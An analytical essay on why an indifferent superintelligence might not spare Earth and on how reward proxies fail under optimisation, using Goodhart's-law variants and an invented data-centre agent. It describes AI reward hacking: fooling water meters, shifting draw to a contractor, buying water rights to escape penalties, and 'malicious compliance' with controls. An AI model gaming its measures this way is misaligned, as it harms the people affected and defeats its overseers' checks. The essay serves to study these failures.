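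Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, put a number on what sparing Earth would cost. His essay, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, dates from 2024. It imagines superintelligences that enclose the Sun in a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all of its light, and asks whether they would leave a gap for Earth. The share of sunlight they would give up is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. With r for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun:

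πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he has so much more. In the same way, a superintelligence with no interest in Earth would be slightly worse off for leaving a gap to let that sunlight through, and would get nothing in return. Yudkowsky adds that if it did care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for it to provide for them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

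Readers raised some good objections in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or around 0.1% of his wealth, which is a far larger share than 4.5 parts in ten billion. Another thought the fairer comparison was with someone whose small company Arnault had taken over, and who asked to keep drawing the $77 a year it used to earn. Several cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that a superintelligence might care about people a little, which could be enough.

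However, another commenter distinguished between caring a little and caring enough. In an economy that is dismantling the planet for parts, air and food are expensive, and an AI that would pay one dollar to keep you alive won't pay for them. Yudkowsky's figure covers only the sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth. The AI would also have to leave the planet's metals alone and wait longer to fetch metals from further away. The total sacrifice is therefore larger, though probably still small for a civilisation that owned the rest of the solar system.

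The argument refutes the claim that abundance alone will protect people. It is less discouraging for a designer who can influence what the AI values, because it implies that even a very weak preference for keeping Earth sunlit would be enough to make the AI leave Earth its sunlight.

### Restraint out of self-interest

An AI might also spare people because it gains from them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first released in November 2025), Thompson imagines an ASI that gives human welfare no weight and needs zinc, which people own. If governments can credibly punish theft, the ASI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less, so the ASI has a reason not to take everything.

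Suppose it has no rivals either. It can seize all the zinc now and gain S, but people will then have little reason to produce more, so it gets only s in each later period. Alternatively, it can take a share that leaves people willing to work, and get T every period. Its discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. Thompson shows that it will settle for the share if

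δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented values of S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, this requires δ to be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be more patient than that. He warns that designers who make an AI short-sighted, hoping it will seek less power, may cause it to loot.

His last case is an ASI that can steal only once. People can produce just enough for themselves until the ASI pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Full confiscation therefore happens only if the ASI is impatient and people can't punish or escape it.

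This is a real challenge to the view that a powerful, indifferent AI must cause disaster, but it depends heavily on s being smaller than T. Thompson assumes that an ASI gets less from people after robbing them than it would by taxing them, but the ASI might take over the mines and run them better itself. If s were 50 in the example, δ would have to be at least 60/50, or 1.2, and no agent is that patient.

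Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his view, the ASI would leave zinc to people because it had better uses for its time. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence, pointing out that comparative advantage doesn't imply that what people produce is worth more to an ASI than the land and sunlight they use to produce it. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay. One commenter on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky never shows that trade would fail, and argued that people would fight back, so dismantling them would take more resources. That seems fair. Together, the two arguments show only that trade could save people but might not, and the disagreement is mostly about how much an ASI would still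 want from people.

Thompson's reasoning also suggests a problem with separation. His ASI holds back because it wants what people make, but an ASI that lived among the asteroids on hyperwaffles would not have that reason. A policy that moved AI off human resources could therefore remove one of its selfish reasons to keep people productive. Keeping AI dependent on people isn't an attractive alternative, though. Thompson compares the patient ASI to a rational autocrat, and such a ruler could leave people enough to keep working without leaving them everything they need.

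### Harm without taking anything

Soares points out that an AI could take nothing from Earth and still freeze the biosphere by wrapping the Sun in a shell. Thompson acknowledges a milder version of this problem, in which a self-sufficient ASI would have little reason to steal but might still do people serious harm as a by-product of its work. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is doubtful that they would have anything a self-sufficient ASI wants.

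Orbital data centres are already a small example of this kind. In CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (December 2026), astronomers and other experts warn that the satellites could be more visible to Americans than the data centres on the ground. Supporters say the satellites would spare communities the noise and other effects of a nearby data centre. If both are right, a town would keep its water but see fewer stars, and measuring only its water use would miss the loss.

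An AI may also have reasons to interfere with people that are unrelated to their resources. Soares thinks a superintelligence would want to stop the people who built it from building another. In the separation post, mkualquiera accepts a version of this, writing that if people tried to build new ASIs to serve the human economy, the original ASI would come to see them as a threat. Peaceful separation would therefore require people to give up a technology for little in return. When a reader suggested that, on this view, humanity would at best not benefit from building an ASI, mkualquiera agreed that avoiding one entirely would be best.

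### Whether paying for avoidance produces it

There is some evidence that such an incentive can work. Two Claude models in *HarvestBench* almost always spared the animals once the animals counted towards the score. But the borehole example shows how the same incentive can fail.

mkualquiera predicts something similar under the name "malicious compliance". An ASI that people forced to serve them would obey the letter of their controls while defeating the purpose, and would gradually change what counted as obeying. The post uses this as an argument against control and in favour of letting the ASI go. But an agreement about who uses which resources is also a set of rules, and so is a reward for staying away. Suppose the data-centre agent buys the water rights of every farm in the valley and the farmers leave. Nobody uses that water any more, so the company can truthfully take it off the list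 of resources "used by people", and the agent can then pump it without a penalty.

The reward is meant to give an AI a reason to spare people, which Yudkowsky's indifferent superintelligence lacks, but it does so only for the things it measures. A far more capable successor to the data-centre agent might work in space and lose reward for every resource it takes from the surface of the Earth. It could build its solar panels between the Earth and the Sun and keep its full reward, because the light they capture has not reached the surface yet. Leaving that light alone would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion, so a very small penalty would be enough to make it do so, if the designer had thought to include sunlight.

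## Four ways a resource measure fails once it is rewarded

The penalty doesn't cover sunlight and borehole water because nobody listed them. Even a complete list would not make the reward safe, because a measure can also fail on the resources it covers. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, all of which can happen at the data centre: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

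A simple model helps with the regressional and extremal variants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write it as

M = G + ξ

G is the true goal, M is the measure and ξ (xi) is the error. For the data centre, G is the water a plan actually saves the town compared with an ordinary day, M is the saving the meters record, and ξ is the amount by which the meters overstate the saving. Suppose for now that every plan has the same output, so the agent picks the plan with the highest M.

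### Regressional: selection favours errors

Anyone who selects for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. It occurs whenever the measure is inexact, so Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable.

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero. A plan with a metered saving of m then has an expected real saving of

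E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the variances are equal, this is m/2. A plan with a metered saving of 8 should really save about 4, and the other 4 is meter error. But a plan with a metered saving of 6 should save only 3, so the agent is still right to prefer the first plan. If G and ξ both have a standard deviation of 1, the average results for the winning plan are:

| Plans compared | Metered saving | Real saving | Overstatement |
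|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A designer who believes the meters will be more disappointed the harder the agent searches, but the town still gains from the search. The designer will be disappointed even when there is nothing to gain. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

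Independence is a strong assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. If G and ξ are jointly normal with covariance c, the multiplier on m becomes

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

With equal variances this is still one half, unless the error exactly cancels the goal. It is negative only if c is below −Var(G), but then the measure would have been negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and no sensible designer would have chosen it. So if all the variables are normally distributed, a proxy that is useful at first remains useful.

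### When large errors are not rare enough

Meter errors may not be normal. Most could be tiny, with an occasional large one when a sensor sticks or the software drops a digit. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose G is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the error ξ is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The table compares three ways for a plan to reach a metered saving of 10, both with this error and with a normal error of standard deviation 1.

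| Route to a metered saving of 10 | Probability, normal error | Probability, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Real saving of at least 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Real saving and error both at least 5 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Error of at least 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ |

With normal errors, a very high reading most likely comes from a good plan combined with a lucky error, but with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from a single enormous error. In this example, a plan with a metered saving of 3 should actually save about 1.2, but one with a metered saving of 10 should save only about 0.4. An agent that always picks the highest reading therefore passes over better plans.

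Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Suppose the goal and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal falls back to its average over all plans as the agent demands ever higher scores. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal instead rises without limit.

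A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post that fed into the paper, objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. A coauthor replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a standard term in machine learning, and that a random outcome could be terrible if a very capable system caused it. The commenter seems right about the data centre. The town would be no worse off than under an average plan, although the designer would believe it was saving a great deal of water.

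El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak and a strong form of the law by the correlation between the measure M and the goal G among the plans with the highest M. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form and define the weak and strong forms by what happens to the expected value of G.

| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not a separate form | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still rises to its maximum |
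| Weak | The correlation is near zero, so further selection is useless | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation is negative, so further selection does harm | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The normal case is benign. The two papers can give the same case different names. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law (like 1/x³ above), the expected goal first rises with selection and then drops back to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong because selection past a certain point reverses the earlier gains. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it weak because the expected goal falls only to its average, not to its minimum.

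Simple arithmetic explains this surprising negative correlation. Suppose the agent considers only plans with a metered saving of at least 10. A plan that really saves nothing needs an error of at least 10 to qualify. Under the 1/x³ law such errors average 15, so the average reading is also 15. A plan that really saves 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 13.5, so the average reading is 14.5. Among the plans that qualify, the worse one therefore tends to have the higher reading.

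El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore warn against selecting too narrowly. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of plans can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and an agent that picks the best of a million plans is selecting the top 0.0001%. The warning doesn't apply to every distribution. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only when the agent selects about one plan in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring plans.

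The failure can be much worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance whatever the goal's value. Extreme errors need only be most common where the goal is worst, as they would be if the town's meters mostly failed during droughts. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors occur with small values of the goal. At a threshold of 10, the expected goal is about 1/100 with one error distribution and about 1/10,000 with another whose tail is lighter, so a designer can't judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone.

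Evidence about real proxies is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score language models' answers during training, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. In theory, heavy optimisation against such scores should be safe if their errors are independent of answer quality. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), found that optimising against small reward models eventually made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality.

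*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can write G down, so nobody can know the tail of ξ or find in advance the point at which optimisation starts to do harm. It adds that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is more convincing, since not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is bad. The data centre's designer could at least estimate ξ by sending inspectors to people's homes. But a thousand inspections would probably miss a fault that affects one plan in a million, and an agent that compares a million plans would probably find it.

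### Extremal: the relationship holds only in the normal range

The extremal variant can occur even when the meters are perfect. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that people learned how the proxy relates to the goal under ordinary conditions, and that relationship may break down once someone pushes the proxy to an extreme. In the model M = G + ξ, the error ξ then depends on how far the agent has pushed the proxy, so it is no longer noise.

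One way this happens is through a change of regime. Suppose the site normally draws 30 units of water a day, and the designer's records cover days on which it drew between 10 and 30. On those days, every unit the site saved was an extra unit for the town. But if the site draws less than 5 units, the water stands in the pipes for so long that it goes stale, and the utility has to flush away 20 units:

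G = M if M is at most 25

G = M − 20 if M is above 25

Cutting the draw to 6 gives a metered saving of 24, all of it real. Cutting it to 2 gives a metered saving of 28 and a real saving of 8. The agent chooses the second plan. The designer could not have foreseen this from the records, in which M and G were perfectly correlated.

In the other way, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the formula is too simple, but nobody notices in the normal range. Suppose the true harm from drawing e units of electricity in an hour is e + e²/100, while the penalty counts only e. Each unit powers jobs worth 3, and β is 2.

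| Draw in one hour | Metered draw | True harm | R | R with the true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | −100 |

At 10 units the simplification hardly matters. At 100 units it turns a plan that does serious damage into the best plan available.

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post in which Garrabrant introduced the four variants, illustrates them with the example of choosing basketball players by height. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, so a coach who picks the tallest will usually get a decent player but not quite the best. This is the regressional variant. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, illustrates the extremal variant. He was 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

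Garrabrant also gives a geometrical version, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated across a cloud of points cut off at the edge of a large disc. If you sample a few points and take the one with the highest proxy value, it will usually have a good goal value too. If you sample enough of them, you will end up near the disc's furthest point in the proxy's direction, where the goal is zero. The disc's edge, which represents the limits of what is possible, then determines the result instead of the correlation.

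*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of the post's authors wrote that extremal failures are probably also more important overall. Another commenter doubted that independent noise could represent a proxy that stops working in a new domain.

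### Causal: lowering the reading without lowering the harm

A causal failure occurs when the agent's action to change the measure breaks the link between the measure and the goal. This can happen even if nobody has misunderstood anything. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a correct map of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

In the crudest case, the agent manipulates the measure itself. Many mechanical water meters barely turn when the flow is very slow, so the agent could let water trickle into a tank day and night. The meter would record almost nothing, but the town would lose just as much water.

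A subtler failure occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause. On cool days the site needs less cooling and the townspeople don't water their gardens, so low readings coincide with ample water for the town. If the agent lowers its reading on a hot day by other means, garden watering still drains the supply, and the town benefits less than the records led the designer to expect.

The agent can also intervene on an intermediate step. Suppose the designer puts a pressure gauge in the street main, because good pressure there usually means good pressure in people's homes. The agent installs a small pump next to the gauge. The reading goes up, but the houses at the top of the hill still have no water.

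Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is whether it disappears when you only select cases in which the proxy is already high. If the designer looked through old records for days with low readings, the taps really would have been full on those days. The failure comes from making the readings low. In 2017 Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example and thought such mistakes were easy to avoid. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later gave a hypothetical one. If informative answers are both better and longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

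### Means mistaken for ends

Resources are particularly prone to causal failures because people mostly want them as a means to something else. A household wants water for drinking, cooking and washing. The data-centre agent earns the same reward for water that stays in the ground for ever as for water that reaches someone's kitchen.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study how much damage this kind of confusion can do. They distinguish the reward r of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value V, which also counts the good things it is likely to lead to. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from changes of scale and starting point,

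r̂ = (1 − κ) r + κV

where κ (kappa) is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. They then describe an environment with three states: a common state where the agent spends a lot of time, an unpleasant state that is a means to an end, and the end itself, which is very rewarding but which the agent can rarely reach.

An invented example of a reserve water tank has the same structure. The agent spends 50 days filling the tank for a town, which neither gains nor loses during that time. Each day the tank stays full, the town loses 1 unit of benefit because nobody can use that water. Releasing it when people are short is worth 100 units, but the agent must then refill the tank. The designer knows that a full tank is useful and adds a small reward of 5 units for each day it is full. Suppose people could use the water as soon as the tank is full.

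| Policy | Proxy reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank, release the water, start again | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Fill the tank and keep it full for ever | 5 | −1 |

The agent keeps the tank full while people go thirsty, which is the worst possible policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their environment, even very slight conflation of means and end leads to this policy if the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach. They think other environments are also vulnerable when the agent can't often visit the most rewarding states and can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a means.

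This confusion can arise even when the designer is careful. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and a common method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. But someone who sees one clip end with a full tank and another with an empty one will probably choose the full tank because of what could happen next. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps this way, the method learns value and treats it as reward, even with unlimited data.

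They also cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward model. The player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The model gave high rewards for being near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Rewarding useful steps often speeds up learning, but it is not always safe. Marklund and colleagues point to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell that gives a safe way to do it. For the tank, this would mean rewarding the agent when the water rises and penalizing it by the same amount when the water falls, so that keeping the tank full brings no reward. This works well if the designer knows which rewards are for means. Marklund and colleagues admit that their theorem covers only their small example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. Still, a penalty on draw fits the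 pattern closely, because an agent can leave water unused indefinitely.

### Adversarial: someone exploits the accounts

The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from the designer's, such as a supplier to the data centre. Suppose a supplier knows that the designer accepts only cooling offers with a high reported saving. The reported saving is the real saving plus an accounting error. The supplier can put its most profitable deals where the error is largest, because those offers will pass. Its profits might be unrelated to reported savings across all possible offers, but the two will be correlated among the accepted ones. Manheim and Garrabrant associate this pattern with Campbell's law.

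The agent can also exploit how its resource use is counted. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, a regulator adds an incentive to an agent's goal, and the agent then changes something the regulator ignored or assumed was constant. The data centre's reward has this structure, with output as the original goal and the penalty as the added incentive.

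Suppose the agent can buy chilled water from a contractor next door, whose inefficient plant draws 30 units of mains water on the contractor's own account. Paying the contractor reduces the site's output from 100 to 94, but the site itself then draws only 5 units, so R = 94 − 2 × 5 = 84. This beats the 70 the agent would get by reducing its load. The total draw is now 35 units. Without the penalty, the agent would have had no reason to pay the contractor and would have drawn 30 units by running at full load on mains water, so the incentive, like the cobra reward, has made the original problem worse.

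*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category, and that it depends on who is acting while the other categories are statistical. The criticism is fair, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves classify the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal failure, and the chilled-water scheme manipulates the measure just as the trickling tap does. The label is useful mainly for predicting what happens after a repair. If the designer starts reading the contractor's meter as well, a faulty sensor will not respond, but an agent or a supplier may look for another contractor.

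### Whether statisticians can correct for it

Smith and Winkler, whose three worthless options appeared above, called this kind of disappointment the *optimizer's curse*. They also proposed a cure, which is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to shrink the less reliable estimates more. If the options have a mean value of μ and a variance of σ², and an estimate M has an error variance of s², the corrected estimate for the normal case is

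μ + (M − μ) × σ² / (σ² + s²)

This works well on a small decision problem from Arbital, in which five actions are worth $10 and five lose $20. The ten actions have a mean value of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. Estimation errors have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. The correction therefore lowers a bad action's estimate of $100 to about −$2.70, but a good action's estimate of $10 only to about $9.70, so the chooser now picks the good action.

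If all the errors are normal with the same variance, shrinking changes the designer's expectations but not the ranking, and the agent should still choose the highest reading. With heavy-tailed errors, the right correction changes the ranking. Someone who knew the 1/x³ law would expect a metered saving of 10 to reflect a real saving of only 0.4, and would prefer the plan with a reading of 3. So the statisticians' reply, which *Embedded Agency* puts as "just use Bayes!", is correct for regressional failures, at least in principle.

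The correction relies on numbers that the designer has to estimate. If the designer thought the bad actions' errors had a standard deviation of $10, the estimate of $100 would shrink only to about $68, and the bad action would win again. Arbital warns that a search over a very wide range of options will tend to find such mistakes. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) acknowledges that Bayesian methods are sensitive to prior assumptions, arguably even more so under selection, and tries to reduce this sensitivity by adding a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment.

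An unbiased meter isn't enough either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case that looks like an improvement in measurement. Suppose that real savings have a standard deviation of 1, that the meter's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for plans that save between −1 and 1, and that it measures all other plans perfectly. A very high reading almost always comes from a plan in that range with a large error, because a real saving that large is much rarer than an error that large. A statistician who assumed the same errors everywhere would divide each reading by five and expect a metered saving of 50 to include a real saving of 10, but the real saving would almost certainly be less than 1.

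The correction does even less for extremal failures, because it uses the relationship in the designer's records, which include no days when the water went stale. Arbital argues that having the agent mark down plans because it is unsure about such days would work only if it were unsure in the right places. *Goodhart's curse*, Yudkowsky's name for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, applies to the agent's doubts as well, so a powerful search will tend to find plans that the agent is wrongly sure about. If the agent defines harm as metered draw, better sensors will make it more certain of the metered draw, and therefore more confident about a plan that ruins the aquifer. An agent cautious enough to avoid every such mistake might never do anything, and its designers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe.

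Causal failures persist for a different reason. Shrinkage lets the designer estimate what to expect after observing a low reading, but the estimate doesn't account for the agent causing that reading. Adversarial failures can persist even after a correction that was accurate when the designer introduced it. For example, if the designer starts to discount readings from an unreliable old meter, the agent can route its contractor's water through a new one.

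## What happens to resources the objective leaves out

Statistical corrections can improve the figures only for resources that somebody measures, so they can't help with groundwater if nobody measures it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what an agent does to the things its objective omits, and when people would have been better off without the agent. Neth's case against proxies builds on their model.

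### A shared allowance

The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. True value, U, rises with every attribute. The designer can tell the agent about only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, so the agent pursues a proxy that rises with those J and ignores the rest.

The attributes compete for a shared allowance, which the model represents as a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, on the state of the world s. C rises with every attribute, so raising one eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about the agent's route or methods.

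For the data centre, suppose that four attributes matter: the site's output, the electricity left for people, groundwater and clean air. None can fall below zero, and

True value = output + electricity + groundwater + clean air

output² + electricity² + groundwater² + clean air² ≤ 100

The proxy is output plus electricity, because the designer forgot the other two. The agent might take this route:

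| Output | Electricity | Groundwater | Clean air | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first step harms nobody, because the squares add up to only 79 at the start and the agent can raise output to 5 without taking anything from the town. This step also produces the best possible state. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by taking from the groundwater and the air, and true value ends up 2.9 below where it began. The decline starts slowly, so a designer who checked at the third row would still find that the agent had done a lot of good.

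Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same sum and constraint to a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimizing each pair eventually reduced true value below its starting level.

### Why nothing is left over

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. To see why, suppose the agent stopped at (7, 7, 1, 1). Draining the last unit of groundwater would free enough of the allowance to raise output from 7 to 7.07. This would increase the proxy, so (7, 7, 1, 1) cannot be the final state. The same reasoning applies as long as any groundwater or clean air remains.

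The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. If the town had started at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a true value of 8, the same final state would be a large improvement. Neth points out that the lower limits can protect people, since the agent has to stop taking groundwater when none is left.

He therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, pursuing the proxy to the end must do harm. The condition seems reasonable for a town's water, but harm can also occur without it. In the example, a state with no groundwater could still be worth 17.3, more than the starting value of 17, so Actual Balance fails. The agent still does harm because it also uses up the air.

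### How bad it can get

The loss in the example is limited because adding the attributes together lets plenty of electricity make up for having no water. Suppose instead that true value is the sum of the attributes' natural logarithms. Each halving of the groundwater then lowers true value by the same amount, however little is left.

| Groundwater and clean air, each | Proxy | Sum | Sum of logarithms |
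|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.141 | 14.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.142 | 14.2 | −5.3 |
| 0.0001 | 14.142 | 14.1 | −14.5 |

Cutting an omitted resource from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy by only about a hundredth of one per cent, but that is enough reason for the agent to do it. As the resource approaches zero, the sum of logarithms falls without limit.

The second theorem gives the condition under which this happens. For every level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and satisfy the constraint, ignoring the attributes' lower limits, must be compact. In plain words, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. Full optimisation then ends below any given level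 of value, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The logarithmic example meets the condition once each attribute is measured on a logarithmic scale, where it has no lowest level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their content example meets it too, but this seems to be a mistake. The squared terms in its constraint keep every attribute between −10 and 10, and keep their sum from going below −20. The theorem needs a constraint that keeps loosening as an attribute falls, but a squared term tightens it again once the attribute drops below zero.

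Neth gives a case in which the condition fails and the proxy is harmless. Two attributes satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the agent gives up buys a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, and this never changes. Unlimited harm requires trades that get worse as the agent makes more of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's sensitivity:

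sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the true value gained per unit of allowance when the agent spends a little more on that attribute. When true value is the sum of the attributes, sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ). At (7, 7, 1, 1) it is 0.07 for output and 0.5 for groundwater, so the agent is moving allowance from groundwater to output even though it adds seven times as much true value in groundwater. Under further technical conditions, the theorem applies whenever every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

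A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, restated the second theorem as saying that value can fall without limit unless you can go arbitrarily far without that happening, which makes it sound like a tautology. The reviewer has a point, and the theorem is most useful for showing which trades to worry about.

Neth's objection is more serious. The condition excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get, yet a proxy can ruin a town even if the loss is finite. For example, multiplying the four attributes together ranks the states in the same order as adding their logarithms, but the product can't go below zero, so the condition fails. The agent still takes the town's value from 250 to zero, the lowest possible. The wells run dry whichever scale is used, so whether the loss counts as "unbounded" depends partly on the choice of scale.

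### Longer lists and displacement

The obvious response is to put more on the list.

| Attributes in the proxy | Final state | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Output, electricity | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 |
| Output, electricity, groundwater | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.3 | 0 |
| All four | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 625 |

Each attribute added to the objective helps if the attributes can replace one another. But if each is essential, listing three is no better than listing one, because more electricity can't make up for a lack of breathable air. Adding attributes then helps only if the list ends up including everything that matters, and the designer can't check this by reading the list.

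Protecting one more resource can even make things worse. Suppose a contract requires an output of 7, and the agent must leave people 5 units of electricity. If it takes what it needs equally from groundwater and clean air, both fall to 3.6, and the four amounts total 19.2. The designer notices the wells falling and orders the agent to keep groundwater at 5. The agent switches to waterless cooling powered by diesel generators, which reduces clean air to 1 and the total to 18.

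This is *displacement*, in which harm moves from a measured resource to an unmeasured one or to another party's account, as when the agent bought chilled water from the contractor next door. It does more damage here because the agent takes everything from one attribute, and each additional unit it takes harms the town more than the last.

An agent that cares somewhat about what the meters miss will do less harm. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model such an agent, building on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that people shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can easily measure. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among several kinds of quality. A number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how far the reward drives it, as opposed to the designer's real aims:

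weight on a measured quality = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ)w

where w is the quality's true importance and r its weight in the reward. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities whenever λ is above zero. The four-attribute example fits their model if the effort spent on each attribute is its square. With every w and r equal to 1, groundwater and air end at 3.2 each when λ is 0.5, for a total of 19.0. When λ is 0.9 they end at 0.7 each, and the total is 15.5. Even a little concern for the unlisted attributes keeps them above zero.

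Wang and Huang also argue that the number of things designers need to measure grows faster than designers can add measures. Each new tool can interact with every tool the agent already has, and each interaction can fail in its own way. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check (the 10 tools and 45 pairs), and 100 tools create at least 5,050 (the 100 tools and 4,950 pairs). A designer who could build five measures per tool would cover 91% of the first total and 10% of the second. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit. The falling coverage alone doesn't show this, since most of the 4,950 pairs might hardly matter.

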